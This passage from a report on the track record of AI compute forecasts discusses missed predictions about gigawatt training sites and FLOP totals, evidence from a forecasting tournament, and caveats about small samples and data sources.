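Forecasts of training runs can also be wrong because of errors about the sites they depend on. Around the start of 2025, one forecaster expected one-gigawatt training systems to be built that year and to produce models trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. That is 2 to 12 times the estimated training compute of Astra. No site reached a gigawatt in 2025, and Colossus 2 did not pass that level until 2026.

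Evidence from other fields is of limited use. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and finds that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate but still didn't beat the algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, and they resolved within about three years. OpenAI's trend shows that extending a trend can fail badly over a longer period when growth is fast.

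The ranking by steadiness is based on very few cases. Only two of the chip forecasts cover 2025, the four sites all come from one set of projections, and every score for training compute or cost in 2025 depends on the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI supplied nearly all the figures used to check the forecasts, and several of the forecasts themselves. The chip totals also look steady partly because 2025 had no shock like the one that followed ChatGPT's release. A one-year forecast made just before that release would have done worse than Cotra's five-year forecast of spending.
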